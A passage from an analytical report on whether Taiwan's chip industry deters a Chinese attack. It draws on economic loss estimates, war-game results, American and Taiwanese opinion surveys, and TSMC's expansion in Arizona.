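| Second | 12.4 | 22.3 |
| Third | 15.6 | 37.9 |
| Fourth | 19.6 | 57.5 |

Two months of stock would reduce the first quarter's loss to between 3 and 4 million H100-equivalents. The growth rate might also slow for other reasons, such as a lack of electricity for data centres. The loss from a six-month halt could still exceed the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford counted worldwide in its 2026 report. Developers would have to divide the computing power they already had among training, research and paying customers.

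The supply of wafers may not be what delays recovery most. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 5.9 million chips. Suppose each needs two large pieces of silicon, a wafer has room for 60, and 70% of them work. Nvidia would then need

5.9 million × 2 / (60 × 0.7) ≈ 281,000 wafers a year

or about 23,000 a month. TSMC already processes about 30,000 advanced wafers a month in Arizona. If the American government gave AI priority over phones, that fab could in principle make a large part of what Nvidia needs, although not on TSMC's newest process.

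Those chips would still need advanced packaging, nearly all of which is done in Taiwan, and a large new packaging plant takes two years or more to build and equip. A wider war could also interrupt South Korean memory supplies. AI chip production might therefore partly recover after two or three years. Replacing everything else Taiwan makes would take longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

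If the fabs survived a blockade undamaged, they could restart within months of its end, but the financial damage might last longer. TSMC's ten largest customers were worth $14 trillion in early 2026, so a 30% fall in their shares would cost investors $4.2 trillion. Bloomberg's economists warn that their model may understate American losses because markets and business investment now depend so heavily on AI. *Scared Strait*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that financial markets would react before factories do, and more sharply at first.

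### Separating chips from the rest of the war

A war would cause many losses unrelated to chips. Mayer and colleagues divide the cost of war into lost workers and capital, damage to productivity, and lost trade. Chips account for only part of the lost trade. Full sanctions on China by the Group of Seven rich democracies would cost the world $3 trillion, according to a report from Rhodium and the Atlantic Council that Magnier describes in the *South China Morning Post*. *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that China also has $3.1 trillion of assets abroad that other governments could freeze or seize.

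Lost shipping could cost less than it seems. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026) estimates that closing the main East Asian straits together would cost only about 0.4% of world GDP, because ships can go around them. Closing Hormuz, which has no way around, would cost up to 2.8%. The model counts parts and materials but not finished goods, and it leaves out the loss of Taiwan's chips, which travel by air. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) ranks a Taiwan crisis as worse than one in Hormuz. Both rankings could be right if the loss of chips accounts for the difference.

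Comparing Bloomberg's war and blockade scenarios gives a rough estimate of how much of a war's cost comes from losing Taiwan's chips. The chips are lost in both, but the trade and financial shocks are much smaller in the blockade. The blockade costs the world 55% as much as the war, with figures of 81% for China, 48% for the United States and 31% for Taiwan. These percentages overstate the chip loss because the blockade also brings new tariffs. For South Korea, Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* gives a direct breakdown, with chips accounting for 15.5 of the 23 percentage points lost in a war, trade for 6 and finance for 1.5.

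But China's need for the chips helps deter war only to the extent that it raises the total loss, and it may raise the total by less than the chip loss. Suppose a Chinese electronics factory would lose 30% of its output for lack of chips and 40% because its foreign customers had stopped buying. Bloomberg's economists count only the larger of the two losses in each industry, which is sensible, since a factory with no orders does not need chips. This factory would lose 40% even if it did not need Taiwan's chips, so its dependence on them does not add to the deterrent.

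Many Chinese factories could lose their customers in a full-scale war. Exports equal 20% of China's GDP and support around 13% of its jobs, according to Greitens and colleagues, and electronics make up a large share of those exports. In a blockade that left most of China's trade intact, the same factories would still have customers but not enough chips. The chip shortage should therefore add more to China's losses in such a blockade than in an invasion.

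Logan Wright and Charlie Vest of Rhodium, who wrote the economic chapter of the same study, reach a similar conclusion on political grounds. They think Beijing would start a major war only if it was so committed that economic losses had become secondary. In a limited conflict, Beijing would weigh those losses. Markets would tolerate a good deal of escalation, but the losses would rise sharply once war seemed inevitable.

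In the decision rule's worked example, chips accounted for 20 of the 60 points that China would lose in a war, or one-third. That guess is consistent with these models, but so is any share from almost nothing to about four-fifths.

For the United States, the question is whether intervening would save more than it cost. On Bloomberg's figures a blockade would cost 3.2% of American GDP and a war 6.6%. Suppose intervention either ended the blockade at once, with no loss, or led to the war. It would make economic sense only if the chance of war was below

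3.2 / 6.6 = 48%

If losing the chips would cost 11% of GDP, as McKinsey estimated, and a war would add 3.4 points, as in Bloomberg's figures, the threshold would rise to 11 / 14.4, or 76%. The more the United States depends on Taiwan's chips, the greater the risk of war it could rationally accept to keep them. The calculation leaves out deaths and the danger of nuclear war, either of which could outweigh the loss of the chips.

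## Evidence from war games

Economic estimates suggest how much risk the United States might rationally accept to keep Taiwan's chips. War games show what informed people choose when they face such decisions. In games about chips, American players tried to ration, replace or bargain for them, but the organisers had ruled out war. Players could fight in the best-known games about a war over Taiwan, but the rules of those games did not include chips.

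### What a war game can show

In a war game, teams play governments or armed forces. The organisers describe a scenario, each team chooses its moves, and umpires apply rules to decide what happens. The teams then move again in the new situation. A tabletop exercise is a simpler version in which players mostly discuss their choices, and the organisers may write the opponent's moves in advance.

War games can show which options people think of, which facts they overlook, and how one side's move puts pressure on the other, but they do not measure how likely an event is. Suppose the United States wins every game in which Japan lets American forces use its bases, and loses every game in which Japan refuses. Organisers who play 20 games with Japan's help and 4 without it will report that America won 83% of the time. If they played 4 with Japan's help and 20 without it, the figure would be 17%.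 Neither figure is America's chance of winning a real war, which would depend on what Japan did.

### How the games began

Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, describe a RAND exercise for people from the executive branch, Congress and industries that use chips. RAND staff scripted the actions of China and Taiwan. In the script, China demands unification in 2025, starts inspecting all cargo to and from the island, and bans exports of advanced chips to the United States. The exercise then followed two scenarios. In one, Taiwan agrees to unify after a year, and China takes over TSMC's fabs intact. In the other, Taiwan refuses but tries to appease Beijing by halting exports of advanced chips to every country. China cuts Taiwan's fuel imports, chip production stops, and Taipei threatens to destroy the fabs if China invades.

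The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, held an online game in April 2021 with 30 players from government, industry and civil society, divided into American, Chinese and Taiwanese teams (*When the Chips Are Down*, 2022). In the opening scenario, corrupted code had stopped three TSMC plants for two months, and nobody knew whether the cause was a software failure or a cyberattack. The teams made four moves, each covering a year. CNAS judged the results with a simple model of the chip industry that tracked public opinion, technology, company finances, chip output and demand.

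Researchers working with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) have run more than 70 war games about Taiwan in three projects, including one on an invasion and one on a blockade. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes 24 runs of an invasion game. In most of them, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. China also lost heavily, and the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy.

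*Lights Out?* (Cancian and colleagues, 2025) followed with 26 games about a Chinese blockade in 2028. The organisers fixed how far each side could escalate in 21 games, from boarding ships to a wider war, and let the teams decide in the other five. Taiwan's natural gas ran out after about ten days in every scenario. When Taiwan fought without American forces, Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of the ships heading for the island.

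| Game | Opening event | Runs | Chinese team | Could America go to war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2023 | China inspects Taiwan's cargo | One exercise, two scenarios | No | No |
| CNAS, 2022 | Three TSMC plants stop | 1 | Yes | No, the game covered pressure short of war |
| CSIS, 2023 | China invades | 24 | Yes | Yes |
| CSIS, 2025 | China blockades Taiwan | 26 | Yes | Yes, in some versions |

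### What American players did

Many of the government players in RAND's exercise had not known how heavily their country relied on Taiwan, and they first asked for more analysis. When Taiwan unified peacefully with China, they wanted to act immediately against the risks of trading with a TSMC under Chinese control. The business players wanted to keep buying from TSMC. They opposed cutting off its access to technology or encouraging its engineers to emigrate, and saw their own government as the main danger to their companies.

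This split supports Collins and Erickson's prediction that many of TSMC's customers and suppliers would keep working with it after a forced sale to China. A US government that wanted to make the captured fabs worthless would have to overrule American companies.

The two groups' views moved closer when the supply of chips stopped completely. Business players then wanted the government to decide which companies got the remaining chips. Players also suggested stockpiling chips or recycling old ones. Martin and colleagues dismiss both ideas because each advanced chip is made for a particular product. That rules out a general national reserve, but a company can stockpile its own chips, as Huawei did with processors from TSMC.

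Some players looked for military options even in the scenario where Taiwan had given in. This is a hint that officials might consider force, but the organisers had excluded war. (Their report is not entirely consistent on this, since it also lists breaking the quarantine by force as a possible choice.) Without a military option, players could accept China's demands or support Taiwan through a global depression while the West built new fabs. Martin and colleagues think replacing Taiwan's output would take two to five years even on optimistic assumptions.

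They conclude that dependence on Taiwan could weaken America's will to defend it, because the country would have to bear an economic depression as well as a war. Moving some production elsewhere would, in their view, make Washington and its allies more willing to help. This is the opposite of Addison's intervention argument. In the decision rule's worked example, chips raised the chance of American intervention, q, from 0.35 to 0.5, which was enough to prevent an attack. If dependence instead lowered q from 0.35 to 0.2, the left side would be

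100 − 60 − (0.2 × 100) = +20

and China would attack. But this conclusion is the researchers' own inference. No player refused to fight because of chips, since no player had the choice.

In the CNAS game, the American team asked Taiwan to share technology and allow leading-edge fabs abroad, but the talks failed and relations worsened.

In two of the five CSIS blockade games without fixed limits, the players went to war, with American missiles hitting mainland China and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. The players were reluctant to escalate, but did so through a series of small responses to each other's moves. Eric Heginbotham, one of the organisers, said all the teams in the blockade games often wanted a way out, whereas in the invasion games at least one side often thought it was winning and pressed on.

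Four American specialists who had played at least a short version of the blockade game discussed it at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities opposed sending American forces and said semiconductors "are things that you can invest around". Mackenzie Eaglen of AEI argued for defending Taiwan, but less because of the island's value to the American economy than because of what China might do next if it could change borders unpunished. Neither treated chips as a reason to fight. Two people are a small sample, but if the intervention argument is right, supporters of defending Taiwan would be expected to bring up chips.

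Other games suggest that American players' caution may have little to do with chips. CSIS's *Shadow Risk* reports 20 simulations from autumn 2021 in which China pressured Taiwan without starting a war. Every American team preferred long-term measures, such as selling more arms, to dealing with the immediate crisis.

The blockade games give better evidence on whether intervention could save the chip supply. If no ships got through, Taiwan's electricity production fell to 20% of normal by about the ninth week, enough only for emergency services, so the fabs would have stopped by then. In one game, American and Taiwanese warships escorted convoys to the island. Electricity fell to 35% at its lowest and returned to normal by the end of the 20 weeks, but more than a hundred merchant ships and dozens of warships were lost, and there were thousands of casualties.

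So fighting would not necessarily end chip production for good, though some critics of the intervention argument assume it would. The fabs in that game might have restarted if they were undamaged and the convoys also brought their chemicals. But the organisers had limited the fighting to the seas around Taiwan. When China bombarded the electricity grid, Taiwan had great difficulty keeping the power on.

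### How the Chinese side treated the fabs

The Chinese team in the CNAS game treated Taiwan's chip industry as a prize but tried to get it without an invasion. It bought stakes in TSMC and ASML to gain preferential access to chips, paid for joint research, and offered foreign experts money to move to China. It also kept up restrictions on Taiwan's farm exports and tourism. Military pressure supported these measures or distracted attention from them.

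Taiwan's team played as if the silicon shield worked. It tried to make the United States and China more dependent on TSMC and to give European countries a stake in the industry. The CNAS report compares this to the Gulf states' exchange of oil for American protection, in a passage quoted in Zafar's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*. The strategy explains why the team resisted American requests to build leading-edge fabs abroad. The team's choices show that well-informed people find the theory convincing, but the game could not show whether the shield would stop an attack.

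The game's subject also made chips look important. CNAS asked the teams to compete for the semiconductor industry, so they had little reason to spend their moves on anything else. The Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022) credits the game with showing Taiwan's place in the supply chain, but describes chips as less central to the dispute itself.

In RAND's exercise, the organisers scripted China's ban on chip exports to the United States. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2024), another Washington think tank, likewise ran a scenario in which China disrupted supply chains and weakened confidence in Taiwanese manufacturing. Both exercises show how Americans think China might use chips as a weapon, but they are much weaker evidence of how Chinese leaders would use them.

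The best account of a Chinese team's reasoning in the blockade games comes from Jacob Heim, a RAND researcher who played on one. Heim told the CSIS audience that his team's willingness to escalate depended on whether it could fall back on an invasion if the blockade failed. A team without a strong invasion force would have felt much more constrained. He did not mention a fear of losing chips, which fits the view that chips matter little in such decisions, though the rules gave the team little reason to think about them.

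Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, suggested that Beijing could use chips as a pretext for a quarantine. It could accuse Taiwan of breaking Chinese law on making or exporting chips, and present the quarantine as a domestic police matter.

### How the rules limit the results

The CSIS games begin after China has decided to invade or blockade Taiwan. The self-harm argument is about the earlier decision, when China's leaders might weigh the likely losses and choose to wait. Even if every Chinese team ignored the fabs during an invasion, chips could still have prevented most invasions from starting.

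A blockade game could test the argument better, because China could tighten or loosen the blockade as its losses grew. But *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (Defense News, 2025) lists variables that are nearly all military or logistical, such as the number of cargo ships, the power of Chinese missiles and whether Japan joins in. Cancian and colleagues calculated the weekly effects on Taiwan's electricity and imports but discussed the world economy only in the background chapters, so a Chinese team that stopped a gas tanker did not see electronics factories in China close for lack of chips.

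The results also depend on who plays China. An American researcher may know Chinese military doctrine but does not risk losing power at home if China fails to gain control of Taiwan. Such a player may give Taiwan too little political value, V, and so overstate how easily economic losses would deter Beijing. American military specialists may instead understate the deterrent effect if they know more about missiles than about China's need for chips. Taiwanese experts hold their own exercises. One in 2024 looked closely at the chip industry, including customers' efforts to build supply chains outside Taiwan, according to the technology newspaper DIGITIMES. But Taiwanese players have no better access to Xi Jinping's thinking than American ones.

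The small number of runs adds uncertainty. Two of the five unrestricted blockade games led to general war. Even if those games were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 5% to 85%. CNAS ran its game once and called the outcome "merely indicative".

*Taiwanese Silicon Shield* (Harris, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Salve Regina University, comes closest to testing the theory directly. Harris added rules for chip production to SIGNAL, an experimental game about military posturing and nuclear escalation in which players represented nuclear-armed countries. In a preliminary analysis, Harris found that the silicon shield delayed the failure of deterrence but made it more likely in later rounds. Harris's proposed explanation is that concentrating production in one place raises the stakes, so countries may feel compelled to use force to secure the chips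 or keep them from a rival.

If this is right, the shield delays war at first and later makes it more likely. But a shield that only delayed war could also lead to more late wars. Suppose a group plays 100 games of ten rounds, with a 5% chance of war in each round. Without a shield, about 77 games are still at peace after five rounds, and about 18 of those end in war later. Now suppose a shield prevents every war in the first five rounds and then stops working. All 100 games reach the sixth round, and about 23 end in war after that. The number of late wars rises from about 18 to 23, but the total number of wars falls from about 40 to 23.

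If the shield instead cut the risk to 2% a round at first and then raised it to 10%, about 47 games would end in war, so the shield would do more harm than good. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare the risk in each later round among only the games still at peace.

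## Evidence from opinion surveys

Opinion surveys reach thousands of ordinary people, while war games record the choices of small groups of specialists. Public opinion may limit what an American president can do and affect how long Taiwan would resist. When chips are scarce, Americans seem more willing to defend a country that makes advanced ones, but whether the country is a democracy affects their answers more consistently. Most Taiwanese believe in the silicon shield, though only about half expect American troops to come.

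### Why public opinion matters

Singer (2024) explains in *Public Opinion and National Security*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that voters elect leaders who share their views and leaders adjust their policies to keep voters' support. A president can order forces into action quickly, but a long war needs money from Congress and patience from the public. In late 2025, Glaser told the US Senate that strong public support for Taiwan could help deter China and make intervention possible if deterrence failed (*Reviewing Implementation of the Taiwan Enhanced Resilience Act*). China's leaders can also read American polls, and if they expect voters to oppose a war, they will estimate a lower chance of intervention (q in the decision rule).

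Public opinion in Taiwan affects whether the island could hold out until help arrived. Glaser warns that people who expect no help are less willing to resist.

The respondents in these surveys were Americans and Taiwanese, not people in China. The results are therefore relevant to the argument that the United States would intervene, but hardly relevant to the argument that China fears harming itself.

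### Experiments on chips and democracy

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions and compare their answers. Suppose 500 people read about a threatened country that makes advanced chips, and another 500 read the same description without the chips. If 55% of the first group and 50% of the second would send troops, the estimated effect of the chips is five points. The 95% margin of error on that estimate is

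1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 500 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 500) ≈ 6.2 points

so the gap could easily be chance. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin would be about 3.1 points, and the same gap would be convincing.

Lin, Fu and Chang-Liao (2025), in *Chips and democracy*, used this method in two experiments with Americans, one during a severe chip shortage and one when supply had stabilised. They measured how much support for military intervention depended on whether the country was a democracy and whether it made advanced chips. Chipmaking significantly increased support during the shortage, but the effect was smaller when supply had stabilised. Democracy had a more consistent effect. Lin and colleagues see some support for the silicon shield theory, but conclude that chipmaking alone may not reliably make a country safer in the eyes of the American public.

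Because participants are randomly assigned a description to read, the effect during the shortage is good evidence that chips can change people's answers. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker evidence, since other events in the meantime could also have changed opinion. But it makes sense that people worry more about losing chips when chips are already scarce.

A war over Taiwan would cause a severe chip shortage, so American support for intervention might rise after an attack, but that would deter China only if its leaders foresaw it.

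Not every study has found the result on democracy. Yeh and Wu (2022), in *Is the enemy's enemy my friend?*, surveyed Americans twice and found the most support for defending Taiwan among people who saw China's military as a major threat, but no effect from moral considerations. They asked about Taiwan itself, and many respondents may already have known it was a democracy, so a reminder might have changed little.

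Lin and colleagues also found that Americans were more willing to defend a country that had built advanced chip plants in the United States. If people cared only about their own supply, such plants should have made them less willing. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans also value fairness and partnership. The finding counts against the prediction that American commitment will weaken as fabs open in Arizona, at least among voters.

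### What the 71% figure measures

The Reagan Institute, a Washington policy institute, obtained a more striking number with a weaker method. Its pollsters interviewed 1,257 American adults between 27 May and 2 June 2025. *Results from the Reagan Institute Summer Survey* (Anderson, Shaw and Classen, 2025) reports that 70% supported military action to defend Taiwan if China invaded, and 19% opposed it. The pollsters then gave six reasons to defend the island. The most popular was that Taiwan is one of the world's largest chip producers, which 71% said made them more likely to support defending it.

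But support rose only from 70% to 78% after people had heard all six reasons. At most 30% of respondents did not support military action at the start, so at least 41% (71 − 30) already supported it and still said that chips made them "more likely" to. They probably meant that chips were a good reason for a view they already held.

The poll also cannot show how much of the eight-point rise came from chips. Everyone heard the same reasons, all in favour of defending Taiwan, so there was no comparison group that hadn't heard about chips. Several other reasons persuaded almost as many people. Reagan Institute (2025) found that 70% were swayed by the need to protect allies such as Japan, and the same share by the message that abandoning Taiwan would send to America's adversaries.

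Taiwan's elected government was the weakest of the six reasons: 32% said it made them "much more likely" to support military action, compared with 41% for chips. But in the experiments, democracy had a more consistent effect than chips. People may not know what influences them, or may already have taken Taiwan's democracy into account when they first answered.

In a poll of 1,000 registered voters published in May 2026, 47% at first wanted the United States and its allies to intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Support rose to 65% when voters heard that Taiwan makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Napolitan News Service's *2 in 3 Say US Should Recognize Taiwan and Defend Them* (2026). The 18-point rise suggests that the information matters, but asking again after supplying one fact hints at the answer the pollster expects. Also, Taiwan's share of advanced chips as a broad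 class is closer to 70%.

Far fewer people mention economics when pollsters ask why Taiwan matters. In a later Reagan Institute survey, 23% cited commitments to partners, 16% democracy and sovereignty, and 14% economic concerns, Taiwan News reports. Chips would have been only part of that 14%.

### How much support there is

American support for defending Taiwan varies greatly between polls. In July 2025, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, found 43% in favour of sending troops, weeks after the Reagan Institute found 70%. *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*, by Kafura, Jin and colleagues, compares the Council's results with a Taiwanese survey. The table also includes the Reagan Institute's *Reagan National Defense Survey Shows Record Public Support for Taiwan, Ukraine, NATO* (2025), older polls listed by the Global Taiwan Institute (2025), and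 a YouGov poll cited by Glaser.

| Pollster | Date | What the question asked about | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Council | 2021 | Using American troops | 52% |
| International Public Opinion Lab | 2022 | Defending Taiwan | 61% |
| The Economist and YouGov | 2023 | Protecting Taiwan with military force | 37% |
| Reagan Institute | May–June 2025 | Taking military action | 70% |
| Chicago Council | July 2025 | Sending American troops | 43% |
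| Chicago Council | July 2025 | Using the navy to break a blockade | 47% |
| Reagan Institute | October–November 2025 | Committing American forces | 60% |

Question wording probably explains much of the variation. "Military action" can mean missiles fired from a distance, while "troops" suggests soldiers who might die. The Chicago Council's blockade question also mentioned the risk of direct conflict with China. In the YouGov poll, 41% said they did not know enough to answer, an option that many polls don't offer.

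In Chicago Council polls, Americans' support for sending troops to defend Taiwan fell from 52% in 2021 to about 36% in 2024. The 2021 poll took place during a chip shortage, so the fall fits the experimental results, but a change in Americans' general attitude toward foreign wars could also explain it.

Respondents' party affects their answers less than the wording of the question does. In the Reagan Institute's summer 2025 poll, 75% of Democrats, 70% of Republicans and 55% of independents supported military action. A year later, 72% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats said Taiwan's security mattered to America's security and prosperity, according to Focus Taiwan's *Two-thirds of Americans say Taiwan's security matters to U.S* (2026).

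### What Taiwanese people think of the shield

In February 2025, a foundation chaired by the opposition politician Johnny Chiang surveyed 1,042 Taiwanese online (Taipei Times, 2025). Of the respondents, 62.5% agreed that the chip industry was a "silicon shield" that would lead the United States and other Western countries to intervene militarily, and 30.8% disagreed. A larger share, 83.8%, agreed that the industry safeguards Taiwan against Chinese military threats, so at least a fifth thought that chips protect Taiwan but did not agree that they would lead other countries to intervene. The foundation recruited respondents through Facebook advertisements, which may have attracted people with strong opinions.

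Singer surveyed 2,501 people in Taiwan in May and June 2024 and asked them to rank five possible influences on an American decision to defend the island. Dependence on chips came first for 40%. Only 19% thought it would be the main influence on a Chinese invasion, behind Xi's ambition (38%) and turmoil inside China (21%). These answers suggest that Taiwanese people find the intervention argument more convincing than the self-harm argument. But all the respondents had first read that many people believe chips protect Taiwan, which probably made chips seem more important.

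Many Taiwanese also worry about TSMC's factories abroad. In the February 2025 survey, 84.8% said the government should not let TSMC transfer its 2 nm process to the United States, even under stronger pressure from Trump. The German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan’s Growing Distrust of the United States* cites a Global Views Research poll in which a majority thought that making advanced chips in America weakened the shield, and more than 80% thought TSMC was investing there because of American pressure. But APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security* reports that Wen-Chin Wu of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, found sharp disagreement over whether the investment harms Taiwan's security or improves it by strengthening ties with Washington.

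An experiment in Singer's survey casts some doubt on how strongly people worry about losing TSMC to Arizona. Some respondents read that the United States could overtake Taiwan in making the most advanced chips within five or ten years, others read the same about China, and a control group read neither. Singer then asked whether they would accept a 10% rise in the cost of living to restrict Taiwan's chip exports. About half of the control group said yes, compared with 59% of those who had read about China. Reading about American competition made no significant difference, even when respondents also read that America was bringing in foreign manufacturers. But people who fear losing TSMC might still see little point in restricting exports.

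Party mattered much more than the descriptions. The governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) stresses Taiwan's separateness from China, while the Nationalist Party (KMT) has closer historical and cultural ties to it. In the control group, Singer's model predicts that 69% of DPP voters in their forties would accept the higher cost of living, compared with 41% of KMT voters the same age. A change of government could therefore affect how much Taiwan would sacrifice to keep its lead in chips.

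### Whether Taiwan expects American help

People can believe in the shield without expecting American help. The Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR), a Taiwanese government-backed think tank, has asked about such help in several surveys. The table gives its results as reported in the Taipei Times, DW's *Most Taiwanese would defend island against China, poll finds* (2024) and Kafura and colleagues.

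| Date | Question | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Would the United States use force to defend Taiwan? | 40% |
| August 2022 | The same | 49% |
| Published October 2024 | Would it send its military to help? | Just over half |
| August 2025 | Would it send troops if China invaded? | 51% |
| August 2025 | Would its navy break a blockade? | 41% |

The nine-point rise in 2022 took five months, during which the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips hardly changed. An INDSR researcher attributed the rise to American aid to Ukraine. Wu's surveys recorded a fall of about ten points after Trump's election, although INDSR's figures for 2024 and 2025 show no such drop. Taiwanese expectations seem to follow changes in American leadership and conduct in other wars more closely than changes in the chip trade.

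The share of Taiwanese who consider the United States a credible country fell from about 45% in 2021 to 34% in January 2026, according to an Academia Sinica survey of 1,206 people reported in the Taipei Times (2026).

The same survey offers little evidence that willingness to resist depends on American help. It found 58.7% willing to resist an invasion "at all costs" without American forces and 56.5% with them, a difference within the margin of error. Willingness was higher among DPP supporters. By contrast, NSI's *Public Support for War in Taiwan Briefing* (2024) reports that hearing about American military assistance raised willingness to fight by 7%. Wording may explain part of the gap between the two results, since Wu found that the phrase "at all costs" makes people, especially the young, less willing to say they would fight.

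### From survey answers to wartime choices

Leaders can change public opinion as well as follow it. Only 34% of Americans could find Taiwan on a map in a 2022 poll that Glaser cites, and people who know little about an issue often take their views from politicians they trust. A president who wanted to fight could stress the chips and Taiwan's democracy, while one who wanted to stay out could stress the danger of nuclear war. Peacetime polls cannot show which argument a president would make, or whether a president would act against public opinion.

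Fighting would also make it much clearer to Americans what they would lose by defending Taiwan. In the Reagan Institute's summer 2025 poll, support for tariffs on China fell from 53% to 41% when the question mentioned higher prices. Heavy casualties could reduce support for defending Taiwan by far more. But if Chinese missiles hit American bases in Guam or Japan, as they did in some of the CSIS blockade games, many Americans might support a war whatever they thought about chips.

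## Chip factories built outside Taiwan

TSMC has one working fab in Arizona and a second due to start in 2027, and it plans a total of twelve fabs and packaging plants there. By 2030, the Arizona fabs might make about a fifth of TSMC's advanced wafers. Taiwan will keep the newest processes and most of the research, along with nearly all of the packaging for at least the next year or two.

### TSMC in Arizona

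The first fab, in Phoenix, makes 4 nm chips. Apple says the fab will produce more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If a wafer yields 500 working chips the size of a phone processor, Apple needs 200,000 wafers a year. That is more than half of the fab's annual output, if Handel Jones's estimate of 30,000 wafers a month is right. Some of Apple's chips are smaller, so its share may be lower, but its orders still take up much of the capacity that could otherwise make AI chips.

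The dates in the table come from GeekRadar, which cites TSMC's own pages, and from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC names its processes below 2 nm in tenths of a nanometre, so A16 follows 2 nm and A14 follows A16.

| Fab | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Working | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Building finished in 2025, machines due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
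| Third | 2 nm and A16 | Machines due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2 nm and A16 | Site preparation under way in July 2026 | No public date |
| Fifth | Not announced | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No public date |

After a fab's building is finished, engineers still have to install the machines and raise the yield, and each customer has to test its own designs on the new line. In January 2026 TSMC brought forward the opening of its second fab, previously planned for 2028, because its American customers had pressed for an earlier date, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). If the third fab also takes about a year from the arrival of its machines, it could start in late 2028, although TSMC has not promised a date that early.

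TSMC's investment pledge has grown much faster than its output. The company promised $12 billion in 2020, $65 billion by 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. At the December groundbreaking, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, spoke of investing another $100 billion. President Trump put the total at $365 billion, and some news accounts also treated the money as new. According to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), TSMC then explained that Wei meant the July pledge and that the total was still $265 billion, but the White House stood by the $365 billion figure. TSMC's figure matches the one in the US Commerce Department's July announcement, published by NIST, one of its agencies.

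TSMC has firm plans for only part of the $265 billion. It lists six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre as "current plans underway", and describes the rest as an intention. A US official told Bloomberg that the total would be ten fabs and two packaging plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*, which would make all four additional plants fabs. But on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the "four or more" additional plants included packaging plants, and that the schedule would depend on the market.

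TSMC expects to invest $60–64 billion worldwide in 2026. If it spent a third of that in Arizona every year, it would take almost 13 years to spend $265 billion there. It would take less time if the budget grew, and more if demand for AI chips fell.

TSMC is also considering a site in Brazos County, Texas. In November 2026, it applied for local tax relief for one fab that would cost $22.6 billion and start operating in 2031 with a 2 nm or newer process. TSMC has not made a final decision and might expand in Arizona instead, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵*.

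### Packaging and memory

TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 but has not said when it will open. Amkor, an American packaging company that works with TSMC, may be ready sooner. When it broke ground on its own Arizona plant in October 2025, it planned to start production in early 2028. Until one of these plants can do advanced packaging in volume, AI chips made in Phoenix will have to go to Asia for packaging.

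Tom's Hardware considers packaging the more important half of TSMC's July pledge, because packaging capacity limits the supply of AI accelerators more than wafer supply does. If that is still true when the second fab opens, the fab's wafers will not relieve the shortage unless packaging capacity also grows.

The United States will also depend on South Korea for memory. SK Hynix plans to package high-bandwidth memory in Indiana from 2028, but it makes the memory chips in South Korea. Micron is building memory fabs in Idaho and New York, and plans to package high-bandwidth memory in the United States. It expected the first wafers from Idaho in 2027. An AI accelerator made entirely in the United States would therefore need Micron's memory as well as TSMC's wafers and a local packaging plant.

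### Intel, Samsung and TSMC's other foreign fabs

Intel put its 18A process, which is in the same class as TSMC's 2 nm, into mass production in Arizona around the start of 2026. Going by process name, Intel's most advanced US-made chips are ahead of TSMC's. But Intel mostly makes its own processors, and designers of AI accelerators have been slow to trust it with large orders. In 2025 Intel postponed the opening of its first Ohio fab to 2030 or 2031.

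Samsung chose Taylor, Texas, for a 2 nm fab. In July 2025 it announced a $16.5 billion contract, which Tesla said was for its next AI chips. The contract gives the fab a major customer, but Samsung still has to overcome the low yields that lost it orders for its 3 nm process.

TSMC's other foreign fabs have mostly served different markets. Its first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, began volume production in late 2024, and TSMC is adding capacity there for camera sensors. A fab under construction in Dresden, Germany, will make chips for cars and industry. Both use older processes, so they would help carmakers more than AI companies if Taiwan's supply stopped. TSMC now plans to make much more advanced 3 nm chips at its second Kumamoto fab, with production due in 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). In late 2025, TrendForce had reported that the fab's schedule would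 depend on demand.

### How much could come from the United States

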